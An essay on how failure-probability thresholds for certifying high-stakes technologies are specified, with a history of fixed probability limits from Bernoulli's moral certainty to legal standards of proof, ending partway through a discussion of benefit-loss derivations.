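# Setting failure-probability thresholds for certifying high-stakes technologies as safe

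## What a failure-probability threshold states

A failure-probability threshold is the highest probability of failure at which a regulator or other approving body will certify a technology as safe. Regulators and standards bodies use such thresholds for aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and the electronics that shut machinery down in an emergency, and researchers have proposed them for AI systems. The thresholds are often very low. In aviation, the threshold for the worst failures is one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour.

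No one can show that a machine will never fail. An engineer can run it for a million hours without a failure, and it may still fail in the next hour. Design analysis covers only the failures that the analysts thought of, and even a mathematical proof about a program leaves out the hardware it runs on and the sensors that feed it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial risk, told the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that even a very remote risk could turn up. A certifier who waited for proof that failure cannot happen would never certify anything. So "safe" has to mean "failure is improbable enough", and someone must specify how improbable that is.

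### The elements of a threshold

A hospital infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A complete threshold for a hypothetical pump might require the manufacturer to show, at 95% confidence, that the pump delivers an overdose large enough to kill an adult no more than once in a million hours of pumping, when used on hospital wards with drugs from an approved list. Besides the probability, this threshold specifies the event, its severity, the unit of exposure, the operating domain and the confidence level. If any of these five is missing, "one in a million" is not enough to determine whether a given pump passes.

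A failure-probability threshold must specify the event whose probability it limits. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car firms, describes a failure as a situation in which a system no longer performs its intended function. It distinguishes the failure from the fault that causes it, such as a coding error. This broad description covers both a drug pump that stops and sounds an alarm and one that silently delivers ten times the dose. A limit on all failures therefore differs from a limit on overdoses, and meeting one can make the other harder to meet. For example, a designer can reduce overdoses by making the pump stop at the slightest sign of a problem, but this causes more stoppages.

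A threshold also states how severe the failure is, because a probability that is acceptable for a bruise may be unacceptable for a death. Industrial firms usually sort outcomes into a few grades of severity. A former ExxonMobil engineer describes this practice in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Injuries might be graded as first aid, hospital treatment, long-term disability or death, and assessors plot the grades against probability on a chart called a risk matrix. A limit on the probability of death alone counts all deaths equally, but HSE estimated that a death soon after an accident typically takes away about 35 years of life, and a cancer death from radiation about 15. On that basis, the cancer death could count as 15/35, or 0.43, of the accident death.

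The operating domain is the easiest element to forget. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, ties the failure probability to a stated distribution of inputs. The failure probability changes with that distribution, even if the program stays the same. Suppose a drug pump misreads one setting in ten for a rare drug and makes no other mistakes. On a ward where that drug accounts for one setting in 100,000, the pump misreads one setting in a million. On a ward where it accounts for one in 1,000, the same pump misreads one in 10,000, a rate a hundred times higher. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure for neural networks in which the regulator must fix the domain along with the permitted failure probability. The certificate covers nothing outside that domain.

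The remaining parts are the unit of exposure, which needs a longer discussion, and the confidence level. Testers estimate a failure probability from a finite number of trials, so the estimate may be off. Here $\delta$ is the threshold and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level, though some papers use $\delta$ for the permitted statistical error. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software that has learned by trial and error, gives the usual rule, which is to certify only if an upper bound on the failure probability, computed at the chosen confidence level, is no higher than the threshold. The confidence level accounts for uncertainty in the estimate, while the threshold is the amount of risk people will accept.

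A small calculation shows that both matter. Suppose a system fails once in 100 independent trials and the threshold is 5%. At 95% confidence the upper bound is about 4.7%, so the system passes. At 99% confidence the bound is about 6.5%, and the same system with the same record fails. Note also what 95% confidence means. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough. It means that the procedure yields a bound that holds at least 95 times in 100. For very low thresholds the required evidence becomes enormous, about three billion failure-free samples for $10^{-9}$ at 95% confidence by the reckoning in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*

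### Units and conversion

A probability of failure is always a probability per something: per hour, per year or per lifetime, or else per flight, per birth, per emergency. Without the unit the number is empty. One failure in a million hours sounds like almost never. But suppose hospitals own 10,000 of the pumps and run each for 5,000 hours a year:

$$10^{-6} \text{ per device-hour} \times 10{,}000 \text{ devices} \times 5{,}000 \text{ hours a year} = 50 \text{ failures a year}$$

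A fleet of pumps that all meet the threshold would still be expected to produce 50 potentially fatal overdoses a year, with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 for each pump. To limit the whole fleet to at most one expected overdose in ten years, a regulator would have to require a threshold of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per device-hour, which is 500 times stricter.

If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one in a time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small. One pump runs for 100,000 hours over 20 years, so $\lambda t$ is 0.1, close enough to the exact probability of 0.095. For the fleet, $\lambda t$ is 50, which is an expected number of failures rather than a probability. The formula also assumes that a pump in its twentieth year is as reliable as a new one, which is false for anything that wears out.

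HSE lists real risks in several units, and some of the figures can be checked against each other. Solo rock climbing carries a risk of death of about 1 in 25,000 per hour. Someone who climbs for five hours every weekend climbs for 260 hours a year, so their yearly risk is roughly 1 in 100, which matches HSE's yearly figure.

The choice of unit can also change a comparison. In the British figures from the late 1980s, the risk of death per million kilometres was 1 in 200 by car and 1 in 5,000 by scheduled airline, so flying was 25 times safer. If average speeds are assumed to be 60 and 800 kilometres an hour, flying was only about twice as safe per hour of travel. Both figures are correct. Risk per kilometre is the right measure for someone who has to get to a particular city, though someone deciding how to spend a working life might well prefer risk per hour.

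Long periods cause similar problems. The Open University's teaching material on risk mentions a hypothetical 70-year lifetime as one possible unit. A limit of one in a million per lifetime is about seventy times stricter than one in a million per year. The engineer in the MIRI essay faces the same problem when he compares experts' estimates of human extinction from AI with industrial limits. He notes that the estimates cover the total risk from a whole field, while the limits cover one source of risk in one year.

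### Individual and societal risk

A threshold must specify whose risk it covers as well as the unit. HSE says that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding would be meaningless, since most people don't hang-glide. Its table gives the risk among those who do as 1 in 670 a year.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the technology kills one exposed person. HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, applies the measure to a hypothetical person at greatest risk, so that including thousands of distant, barely exposed people does not lower the figure. In 1992, HSE would tolerate a risk of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public living near a large industrial plant. It regarded a risk of around 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Risktec, a consultancy, says that hazardous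 industries generally apply the same figures internationally.

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people an accident kills at once. Suppose two plants each have 1,000 neighbours, and each neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of being killed per year. One plant has small accidents that kill a single neighbour about once a century, while the other has an accident only once in 100,000 years, which kills all 1,000. Individual risk and expected deaths per year are the same for both, but most people would not regard the two plants as equivalent.

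Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people. Analysts often plot it as a curve against the number of deaths. The model case for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was Canvey Island, a cluster of petrochemical plants on the Thames. After safety improvements, HSE's assessors put the chance of an accident there capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Large accidents also bring evacuation, ruined land and political shock, which a count of deaths leaves out. HSE also treated the public's extra aversion to many deaths at once as a harm in its own right, a value judgement that one could reject.

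The fleet problem also arises with societal risk. In 1988 HSE suggested limiting a whole programme of reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, because decisions on new power stations are made one at a time. A per-plant limit is easier to administer, but the national risk grows with every plant approved under it.

### A graded scale: IEC 61508

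Many industries use a scale of thresholds instead of setting a new one for each device. The best-known scale is in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508), a 2010 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It grades safety functions, such as closing a fuel valve when a furnace overheats, from Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the most dependable. Each level has two ranges of permitted failure probability, in different units. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

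| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands, or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The figure $10^{-5}$ is at the best end of the left-hand column and the worst end of the right-hand one, so without its unit it could refer to either the most or the least dependable function on the scale.

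The two units suit different kinds of equipment. The engineer in the MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures (a flat tyre), which operators notice in normal running, from hidden ones (a flat spare), which nobody notices until an emergency. An emergency valve may be stuck open for years while the plant runs normally, so the useful measure is the probability that it fails when needed. A failure in a controller that runs continuously may create danger at once, so the natural measure is the failure rate per hour.

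The demand rate connects the two. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, explains in its guidance on the standard that the required probability per demand follows from how often demands arise and how often the hazard may occur. Suppose a plant can tolerate a furnace explosion once in 20,000 years, and the furnace overheats once in ten years. The valve can then be allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If the furnace overheats every year, the limit becomes 1 in 20,000, and the valve needs SIL 4. At one demand a year, the two columns of the table roughly agree, since a year has 8,760 hours and $10^{-4}$ per year is about $10^{-8}$ per hour.

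The level applies to the whole chain of parts that carries out the function. Schneider Electric, another manufacturer, tells its customers to add up the hourly failure rates along the chain. If a sensor, a controller and a valve each have a rate of $4 \times 10^{-8}$, which is within SIL 3, the total is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and the function reaches only SIL 2.

The scale stops at $10^{-5}$ per demand and $10^{-9}$ per hour. IEC says these floors reflect what designers of fairly complex systems can currently achieve. We therefore can't infer from them how much risk people should accept.

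### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability of 1 in 1,000 a year can mean how often an event happens over a long run of similar cases, or how strongly a well-informed person expects it. The second meaning can apply to an event that has never happened. One of HSE's tables includes both kinds of probability. Its figure for fires killing ten or more people in Britain, about one a year, came directly from experience. The figure for an air crash killing 500 people, 1 in 1,000 a year, came from scaling down very limited world experience. The Canvey Island figure was based on a complex set of expert judgements about components, weather and human behaviour. HSE warned that some of the estimates might be too cautious by a factor of up to ten.

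Claims to meet very low thresholds nearly always rest on judgement rather than observed frequency. A single device would have to run continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so a certifier who accepts a claim of $10^{-9}$ per hour for a new design has not observed that frequency. The certifier relies on observed failure rates for the parts and trusts a model of how the parts combine.

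Design errors make this worse. Seals wear out at random, so engineers can estimate their failure rate by counting worn seals. A software mistake is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. The IEC concedes that the probability of such "systematic" failures cannot in general be quantified, yet it lets manufacturers claim the target figure for a safety function once they have met all the standard's requirements, which include rules for avoiding design faults. This may be sensible, since careful work does prevent errors. But the number on the certificate is then based partly on a measured rate and partly on trust in the manufacturer's methods, and a reader cannot tell how much it depends on each.

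### Three separate questions

What the failure-probability threshold should be, whether a system meets it, and who decides are separate questions, but people often confuse them. They usually go wrong by setting the threshold at whatever level the available tests can support. If the tests can support a claim of 1 in 10,000, for example, that becomes the standard.

Levy and Perl designed their procedure to prevent this. An authority publicly fixes $\delta$ and the operating domain before the developer tests the system against them. Levy and Perl hold that engineering alone cannot determine $\delta$, because choosing it means choosing how much harm to accept. IEC likewise defines the four levels but deliberately does not specify which one any particular function needs.

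HSE took the view that the people who have to bear the risk should make the final judgement, with the best technical advice available to them, and that it is "not for experts alone". Levy and Perl ask for a process that is defensible to those affected, but do not say how to run one.

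## Moral certainty and the demand for a fixed number

The proposal that a public authority should fix the permitted chance of error in advance is more than 300 years old. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set how close to certainty a judge must come before convicting. A judge can't be completely certain that a defendant is guilty, just as a certifier can't be completely certain that a machine will never fail. Bernoulli's proposal appears in the fourth part of *Ars Conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing"), published posthumously in 1713, along with a theorem about how much evidence a given degree of certainty requires.

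### Certainty enough to act on

The term "moral certainty" came from theology. Hubert (2023), in *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*, credits it to Jean Gerson (1363–1429), a theologian in Paris who wrote for Christians so afraid of sinning that they could hardly act. Gerson told them they did not need infallible knowledge. A believer who had examined his conscience and followed his own judgement and the advice of others could ignore any slight doubts that remained. If the two sides of a question seemed equally probable, he should wait and look for better grounds.

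Descartes extended the idea from conduct to beliefs about the world. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he defined moral certainty as enough certainty to regulate our behaviour, the kind we have about things we never normally doubt even though they may, strictly speaking, be false. Someone who has never been to Rome can be morally certain that it exists, and someone who finds a key that turns a coded message into sensible text can be morally certain that it is the right key. Hubert points out that this is a higher bar than Gerson's, since we are surer that the outside world exists than that most of our decisions are right.

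Neither of them gave moral certainty a number. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (Shafer, 2026), Luis Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, even applied moral certainty to games of chance without measuring it. It was Bernoulli who brought the concept into a mathematical theory of probability.

### Bernoulli's ninth axiom

Bernoulli, in *The Art of Conjecturing*, treats probability as a part of certainty. Complete certainty is 1, and an event favoured by three of its five equal parts has 3/5 of certainty. Something is morally certain if its probability is so close to 1 that nobody can perceive the difference. Something is morally impossible if its probability is no greater than the difference between moral certainty and 1. So if 999/1000 counts as morally certain, 1/1000 counts as morally impossible. In modern terms, the 1/1000 is a failure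 probability, where failure means a wrong judgement.

He then lists nine rules, or axioms, for sensible people who have to act on incomplete knowledge. The eighth tells them to hold each belief only as firmly as its probability warrants. This works well for beliefs but badly for verdicts, because a judge who is 97% sure of a defendant's guilt can't pass 97% of a sentence. The ninth axiom deals with this problem in three steps:

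1. We can rarely obtain complete certainty.
2. Necessity and custom therefore lead us to treat what is only morally certain as if it were absolutely certain.
3. So it would be useful for the magistracy to fix the limit, for example by deciding whether 99/100 is enough or whether 999/1000 is required.

Bernoulli justifies the third step by arguing that a judge with a fixed point of reference could not favour one side. Suppose a judge thinks it 99.5% probable that each of two defendants, a friend and a stranger, is guilty. Without a fixed limit, he can convict the stranger, acquit his friend, and defend both verdicts as reasonable. With a limit of 99/100 he must convict both, and with a limit of 999/1000 he must acquit both. This is a good argument for fixing some number, but the magistrates could not use it to choose between the two Bernoulli mentions.

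The axiom is also in tension with his definition. If people could not perceive the difference between moral and complete certainty, they would not need a magistrate to say where moral certainty begins. But anyone who kept count would notice the difference between ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 and one. Perhaps he meant that the magistrate should pick a point within a range set by perception, though he does not say so. Hubert takes the two fractions to mean that different situations call for different limits, but the axiom reads more naturally as offering two candidates for a single rule.

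A fixed limit is also only as reliable as the probability the judge compares with it. Bernoulli gives an example in the next chapter of Part IV, translated in *Translations from James Bernoulli* (Sung, 1966). A court has to decide whether a notary fraudulently backdated a contract. Scarcely one notary in fifty would dare to do this, so the contract seems to have a 49/50 chance of being genuine. But this notary has a bad reputation and stood to profit from the fraud. He has also certified hardly believable things, such as a loan of 10,000 gold pieces from a man who owned scarcely 100. Given this evidence, Bernoulli calls fraud morally certain, with a probability of about 999/1000.

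Bernoulli warns the court not to weigh the 999/1000 against the 49/50, which would make the two sides look almost equal. The evidence about this notary shows that the notary is not one of the honest 49, so the general figure no longer applies to him. The warning is sound, but Bernoulli never explains how he arrived at 999/1000. A judge who wanted to favour the notary could put the figure at 998/1000 and still technically follow the rule.

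### The urn calculation

A gambler can count the possible outcomes of a dice roll, but nobody can count the diseases that might kill a person of a given age, so Bernoulli proposed to estimate such probabilities from past cases. He remarked that even the stupidest man knows by instinct that more observations reduce the danger of going wrong. But no one had shown whether the certainty gained in this way can grow without limit. If it had a ceiling, so that no one could ever be more than, say, 3/4 certain of having found the true ratio, experience could never produce moral certainty.

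Bernoulli's test case is an urn that holds 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, so the true share of white pebbles is 3/5. An experimenter who does not know these numbers draws one pebble at a time, notes its colour and puts it back. The observed share of white pebbles is very unlikely to be exactly 3/5 in a long series of draws, so Bernoulli sets limits of 29/50 and 31/50 (58% and 62%). He then asks how many draws are needed to make the observed share at least $c$ times as likely to fall inside these limits as outside them.

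He writes the ratio of white to black as $r = 30$ to $s = 20$, with $t = r + s = 50$. The chance of each possible number of white pebbles is one term in the expansion of a power of $(r+s)$. The terms are largest where the share is exactly 3/5 and shrink on both sides. By comparing the terms near the middle with those further out, Bernoulli finds a number of draws that is certainly enough. The side that needs more draws is the one with too few white pebbles. There he first finds the smallest whole number $m$ that satisfies

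$$m \geq \frac{\log[c(r-1)]}{\log[(s+1)/s]}$$

and the required number of draws is then

$$N = mt + \frac{rt(m-1)}{s+1}$$

For odds of 1,000 to 1, $m$ must be at least $\log 29{,}000 / \log 1.05 = 210.6$, which rounds up to 211. This gives $N = 10{,}550 + 15{,}000 = 25{,}550$ draws. Bernoulli gives 31,258 draws for odds of 10,000 to 1, and 36,966 for 100,000 to 1. The odds have no upper limit, and each tenfold increase requires a fairly modest 5,708 additional draws.

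Greater precision requires many more draws. If the experimenter keeps the odds at 1,000 to 1 but halves the width of the limits, to 59% and 61%, Bernoulli's formula requires about 109,500 draws, more than four times as many. His odds correspond to the confidence level in modern thresholds.

Bernoulli's bound also requires far more draws than necessary. With the normal curve, which later mathematicians supplied, about 6,500 draws are enough for 1,000 to 1. In his preface to Sung's translation, the statistician A. P. Dempster suggests that Bernoulli put off publishing because he could not improve the bound. Dempster also points to a gap in the reasoning. The theorem describes how observations will behave when the share is known, but the experimenter has to infer the share from the observations. Bernoulli seems to have found this inference self-evident, but statisticians still argue about how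 to justify it.

### Leibniz's objections

In 1703 and 1704, Bernoulli described the theorem in letters to the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, which Sung also translated. Leibniz was interested but not convinced. He thought that legal and political questions often called less for fine calculation than for an accurate account of all the circumstances. He also doubted that a finite number of experiments could settle anything that depends on an infinite number of cases. Nature has habits, he wrote, but they hold only in general. New diseases keep appearing, so no number of recorded deaths can guarantee that future deaths will follow the same pattern. He compared the problem to finding the path of a comet from a few sightings, when infinitely many curves pass through the same points.

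Bernoulli replied that even two infinite numbers can have a definite ratio, so the number of possible diseases need not be finite. He said that new diseases would require new observations. He argued that a fifth sighting of a comet that fits a parabola strengthens the case for a parabola, because it rules out the curves that pass through the first four points but miss the fifth. But he admitted that such conjectures would be flimsy if we could not assume that nature prefers simple paths.

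In his reply about new diseases, Bernoulli in effect conceded the objection. If someone changes the pebbles in the urn after 20,000 draws, the odds of 1,000 to 1 no longer hold, and the record may not show the change. A certificate that is valid only within a stated operating domain has the same weakness. Leibniz accepted that an imperfect estimate from experience would still be useful and sufficient in practice, so he and Bernoulli disagreed less about what to do than about what could be proved.

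### Different mistakes, different numbers

In his third axiom, Bernoulli asks whether a court may declare dead a man who left the country and has not been heard from for twenty years. The long silence and the dangers of travel suggest he has died. But he was careless and disliked writing, and his letters may have gone down with a ship. Bernoulli tells the court to weigh both sides but doesn't say how it should rule.

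His nephew Nicolaus Bernoulli gave a numerical answer in a law thesis of 1709. Using figures on how long people live, he proposed that a court could treat an absent person as dead once it was twice as probable that he was dead as that he was alive. That is a probability of 2/3, far below the 99/100 that his uncle considered for moral certainty. A lower threshold makes sense here because the mistake is easier to correct. Heirs can usually give back at least part of an estate if the absent person returns, while a court can't undo an execution. Waiting for 99/100 would also keep the family from the property for many more years. So even a single legal system shouldn't use one fixed number for every question.

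### Buffon and the fear of death

The French naturalist Buffon thought he could find the number in human behaviour, without a magistrate to set it. His 1777 essay, translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010), starts from the claim that no fear affects people more than the fear of death. If people ignore a given chance of dying, he argues, they should ignore an equal chance of anything else. From mortality tables, he finds odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will survive the next 24 hours. He reasons that a man of that age has his full reason and experience, yet does not worry in the morning about dying before the next one. Buffon concludes that people should treat any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero.

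He applies this to a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks. A man who buys a single ticket should have no hope of winning, since his chance is no greater than the chance of death that he ignores every day. If the man buys a ticket every day, one could bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, another of Jacob's nephews, liked the method but not the result. He wrote to Buffon in March 1762 that the mortality tables include people who are already ill, and who do fear death. The risk that a healthy man ignores is therefore smaller than the tables suggest, so the limit should be closer to 1 in 100,000. Buffon admitted that the odds for a healthy man might be somewhat better than 10,000 to 1, but he saw little need to go as far as 100,000 to 1 and said the difference did not affect his main conclusions. A factor of ten is a whole level on the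 IEC's scale for safety functions, so the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer.

A bigger problem is that Buffon gives no reason for choosing a period of 24 hours. His odds for one day correspond to a risk of about 1 in 245,000 for one hour, and a healthy man of 56 doesn't fear dying in the next hour either. Over a 30-day month the risk is about 1 in 340, and over a year it is about 3.5%, which is enough to make many people write a will. The same man's lack of fear would support a limit of 1 in 245,000 or 1 in 340, depending on the period.

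Buffon also answers objections, in the translation by Hey and colleagues. One possible objection is that people do act on the risk of sudden death. For example, if a friend leaves a large sum with us, we write a note the same day to say whose money it is. Buffon answers that we do this out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, and that we often do more for others than for ourselves. This may well be true, but it makes his number less useful for public decisions, because a regulator always acts for others and the risks that people ignore for themselves are the wrong guide.

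Buffon also had a rule for reaching moral certainty from experience. If an event with an unknown but constant cause has happened 14 times in a row, he puts the odds that it will happen again at $2^{14}$ to 1, or 16,384 to 1, which is more than his limit requires. Anyone who applied this rule to machines would certify them far too easily, because after 14 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is still about 19%. Buffon did exclude effects of chance from the rule, so it wouldn't cover random breakdowns. But the rule assumes that the cause is constant, and a tester can't know that from 14 successes.

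### Condorcet and wrongful convictions

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used a similar comparison in his 1785 essay on majority decisions. He held that an innocent person's risk of being convicted by a court should be no greater than the risks people run in ordinary life without fear. Unlike Buffon's limit, this one applies to an institution that can change its rules to meet it. Condorcet could work out how large a majority judges must reach to convict.

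Suppose each judge is right nine times out of ten, the judges err independently, and guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote. Each vote for guilt then multiplies the odds of guilt by 9, and each vote against divides them by 9. If the votes for guilt outnumber the votes against by $k$, the odds of guilt are $9^k$ to 1. A majority of four gives 6,561 to 1, and a majority of five gives 59,049 to 1, so the court would need a majority of five to exceed Buffon's 10,000 to 1. If each judge is right only eight times out of ten, the odds are $4^k$ to 1 and the court needs a majority of seven.

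The weak point is the assumption that judges err independently. Judges in the same trial hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead all of them at once. Extra votes then add much less certainty than the formula implies. Engineers face the same difficulty when they install several copies of a safety device and one design fault disables them all.

### Practical certainty in statistics

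In the nineteenth century, French mathematicians extended the search for a fixed number to statistics. Pierre-Simon Laplace proved in 1810 that the average of many independent observations approximately follows the normal curve. A statistician could therefore calculate the chance that an average was wrong by more than a given amount, but still had to decide when that chance was small enough to ignore.

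Laplace seems never to have named a level. Joseph Fourier, who worked for the statistics bureau of the Paris region, named one in 1826. Shafer suggests that Fourier may have been the first to do so, though Buffon's 1 in 10,000 is half a century older. Fourier published a table of limits that an error would exceed with probabilities from 1/2 down to 1 in 20,000. The last limit is about four standard errors from the estimate (the standard error measures the typical size of the error). Fourier rounded this limit up slightly and treated any larger error as certain not to happen.

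In the theoretical parts of his 1837 book on the probability of judgements, Siméon-Denis Poisson asked for limits at least as wide as Fourier's, but he relaxed them when he analysed real data. French courts had convicted 25,777 of the defendants in 42,300 criminal trials between 1825 and 1830, a share of 0.6094. Poisson gave a probability of 0.9953 that this share was within 0.0067 of the underlying rate, and called that "very close to certainty". The chance of error is about 1 in 213, nearly a hundred times Fourier's.

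Jules Gavarret adopted Poisson's figure for medicine in 1840, in the first book on using probability to judge treatments. He thought the level should be high enough to leave no doubt in people's minds, but should not require too many observations. He admitted that choosing such a level himself would have been delicate, but he relied on Poisson's authority instead. The second condition lets the available evidence influence the standard, which is risky for the reason Levy and Perl give for fixing the threshold before testing begins.

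The choice of level can change which treatment a doctor uses. In one of Gavarret's own examples, 100 of 500 patients die under one treatment and 150 of 500 under another, so the death rates differ by 0.10. At Poisson's level the limit of possible error is 0.077, and Gavarret concludes that the first treatment is better. At Fourier's level of 1 in 20,000, the limit would be about 0.110. A doctor who followed Fourier would therefore have no proof that the second treatment was worse, and might go on using it.

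In 1833 Antoine Augustin Cournot, a mathematician and economist, wrote that people regard odds of 1,000 to 1 as almost equivalent to certainty. Ten years later he preferred Fourier's limit of 1 in 20,000, and French teachers of statistics used his "extreme limit of deviation" until after the Second World War. Cournot also saw that a fixed limit is easy to get around. Statisticians of his time compared the share of boys among legitimate and illegitimate births, and in towns and the countryside, and they could also compare it by season or by the parents' religion. The more comparisons they tried, the more likely they were to find a striking difference by chance, and readers saw only the comparison that produced it.

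The meteorologist Gilbert Walker quantified the problem in 1922, when he examined a claim to have found regular cycles in wheat prices. There was only about a 1 in 20 chance that luck alone would make a given cycle look as strong as those claimed. But the data allowed about 51 independent cycles, so the chance that at least one would look that strong was 0.926. A much lower limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Even at Cournot's 1 in 20,000, someone who tries 1,000 comparisons has about a 5% chance of a false discovery.

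Shafer also describes an error by Laplace that no limit would have prevented. Laplace estimated the mass of Jupiter and claimed that one could bet a million to one on his bounds. Five years after his death, George Biddell Airy showed that the true value lay well outside them. Laplace's odds accounted for random errors in the observations, but they were only as reliable as his model and data. German astronomers such as Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who used the same normal curve, worried more about systematic errors and did not talk about practical certainty.

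### Borel's scale

The French mathematician Émile Borel returned to Buffon's method but made the limit depend on how many people are exposed. Around the time of the Second World War, he proposed treating a probability of one in a million as negligible on the human scale, meaning for one person's decisions. A Parisian's chance of dying in traffic on a given day was about the same, and people would think someone mad for staying at home to avoid it.

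Borel lowered the limit to $10^{-15}$ for humanity as a whole and to $10^{-50}$ for the universe. The first reduction roughly reflects the number of people, so Borel's scale handles the fleet problem better than Buffon's single figure does. But the scale still starts from a risk that people happen to run in one city's traffic, which leaves open whether such habits can justify a limit at all.

### Reasonable doubt

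Courts adopted Bernoulli's term but never his proposal. According to Hubert, moral certainty entered English and American law in the eighteenth century and had merged into "reasonable doubt" by 1824. Prosecutors in those countries must prove guilt "beyond reasonable doubt", and courts have generally refused to say what probability this means.

*Trial by Mathematics* (1971), by the American law professor Laurence Tribe, is the best-known defence of the refusal. Three years earlier, California's Supreme Court had overturned a robbery conviction in *People v. Collins*. Witnesses had described a couple with several unusual features. The prosecutor guessed a probability for each feature, multiplied the guesses, and told the jury that the chance of a random couple having all the features was 1 in 12 million. The multiplication was invalid because some of the features overlapped, since men with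 beards often have moustaches too. Bernoulli had already warned that proofs which look separate may be the same. In 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed a sounder method, in which an expert would show jurors how a statistic should change their estimate of the defendant's guilt.

Tribe objected even to the sounder method. He thought jurors would give too much weight to evidence that comes with a number. The rarity of a palm print on a knife, for example, is easy to quantify, but the chance that someone planted the knife is not. The method also asks jurors to estimate the probability of guilt before they have considered all the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. And if the law stated a number for reasonable doubt, a court would be telling defendants that it was willing to convict a certain proportion of innocent people. Tribe saw a moral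 difference between accepting that mistakes will happen and deciding in advance how many to allow.

Finkelstein and Fairley replied in the same year that jurors who hear a statistic have to weigh it somehow, and may weigh it badly without help. This is a reasonable answer to Tribe's first objection, at least where the statistic is sound. It doesn't address his third, because a jury could use their method without any official number for reasonable doubt.

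A different line of argument, which the law professor John Kaplan had set out in 1968, does lead to a number. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is $k$ times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that $p$ is the probability of guilt. Conviction has an expected cost of $k(1-p)$ and acquittal a cost of $p$, so the court should convict only if

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that $k$ is 10, the limit is 10/11, or about 91%. Bernoulli's 99/100 implies that a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and his 999/1000 implies 999 times. On this view, a jury that convicts someone at 95% has accepted some such ratio, even if nobody has stated it. That weakens Tribe's third objection, since leaving the number unstated does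 not protect innocent defendants. But Tribe was also concerned with what a court tells the people it judges, which the formula does not include.

A high probability may also not be enough for a verdict. Tribe discusses a case in which a blue bus runs someone down, and the only evidence about its owner is that one company operates 80% of the blue buses in town. A civil plaintiff need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, and 80% is well above that threshold. Yet many lawyers would refuse to hold the company liable, because nothing connects it with this particular accident. If they are right, a number can be at most part of the standard of proof.

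Bernoulli's complaint still applies to the present system. One jury may convict at an 85% probability of guilt and another at 98%, each believing that it is applying the same standard, and no defendant can tell which kind of jury he has. A fixed number would give both juries the same threshold, but they could still disagree about how probable the defendant's guilt is.

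## Whether reason alone can fix the number

Bernoulli's argument for a fixed limit did not establish which limit the magistrates should fix, and certifiers face the same gap. They can reason that they need some number, and they can rule out numbers that are clearly too high or too low. It is much harder to see how reason alone could identify one number as correct. Several mathematicians, engineers and economists have tried to derive one, but all their derivations need a premise about what matters, such as how much a life is worth or whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

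### Weighing benefits against losses

The simplest derivation compares averages. Suppose a technology brings a benefit worth $B$ a year, and an accident would cause a loss of $L$. If the probability of an accident in a given year is $p$, the expected loss is $pL$ a year. The technology is worth having if $pL \leq B$, so the threshold is

$$\delta = \frac{B}{L}$$

One formula caps the yearly probability of an accident at the technology's yearly benefit divided by the accident's cost. It has some appeal, because the cap becomes ten times stricter when an accident would be ten times worse, and a useful technology may carry more risk than a useless one. But it can permit risks that no regulator would accept. If a chemical plant brings a benefit of $1 billion a year and could have an accident costing $10 billion, the formula permits a 10% risk of the accident every year. If the whole loss consists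 of deaths, and each death counts as $10 million, the accident would kill 1,000 people and would probably happen within ten years.

One reason is that the formula only finds the risk at which the plant is no better than having no plant. At a 10% risk, the expected losses cancel out the whole benefit. Safety equipment costing 50 million dollars a year might cut the risk to 1%, which would save 900 million dollars a year in expected losses, but the plant would pass without it.

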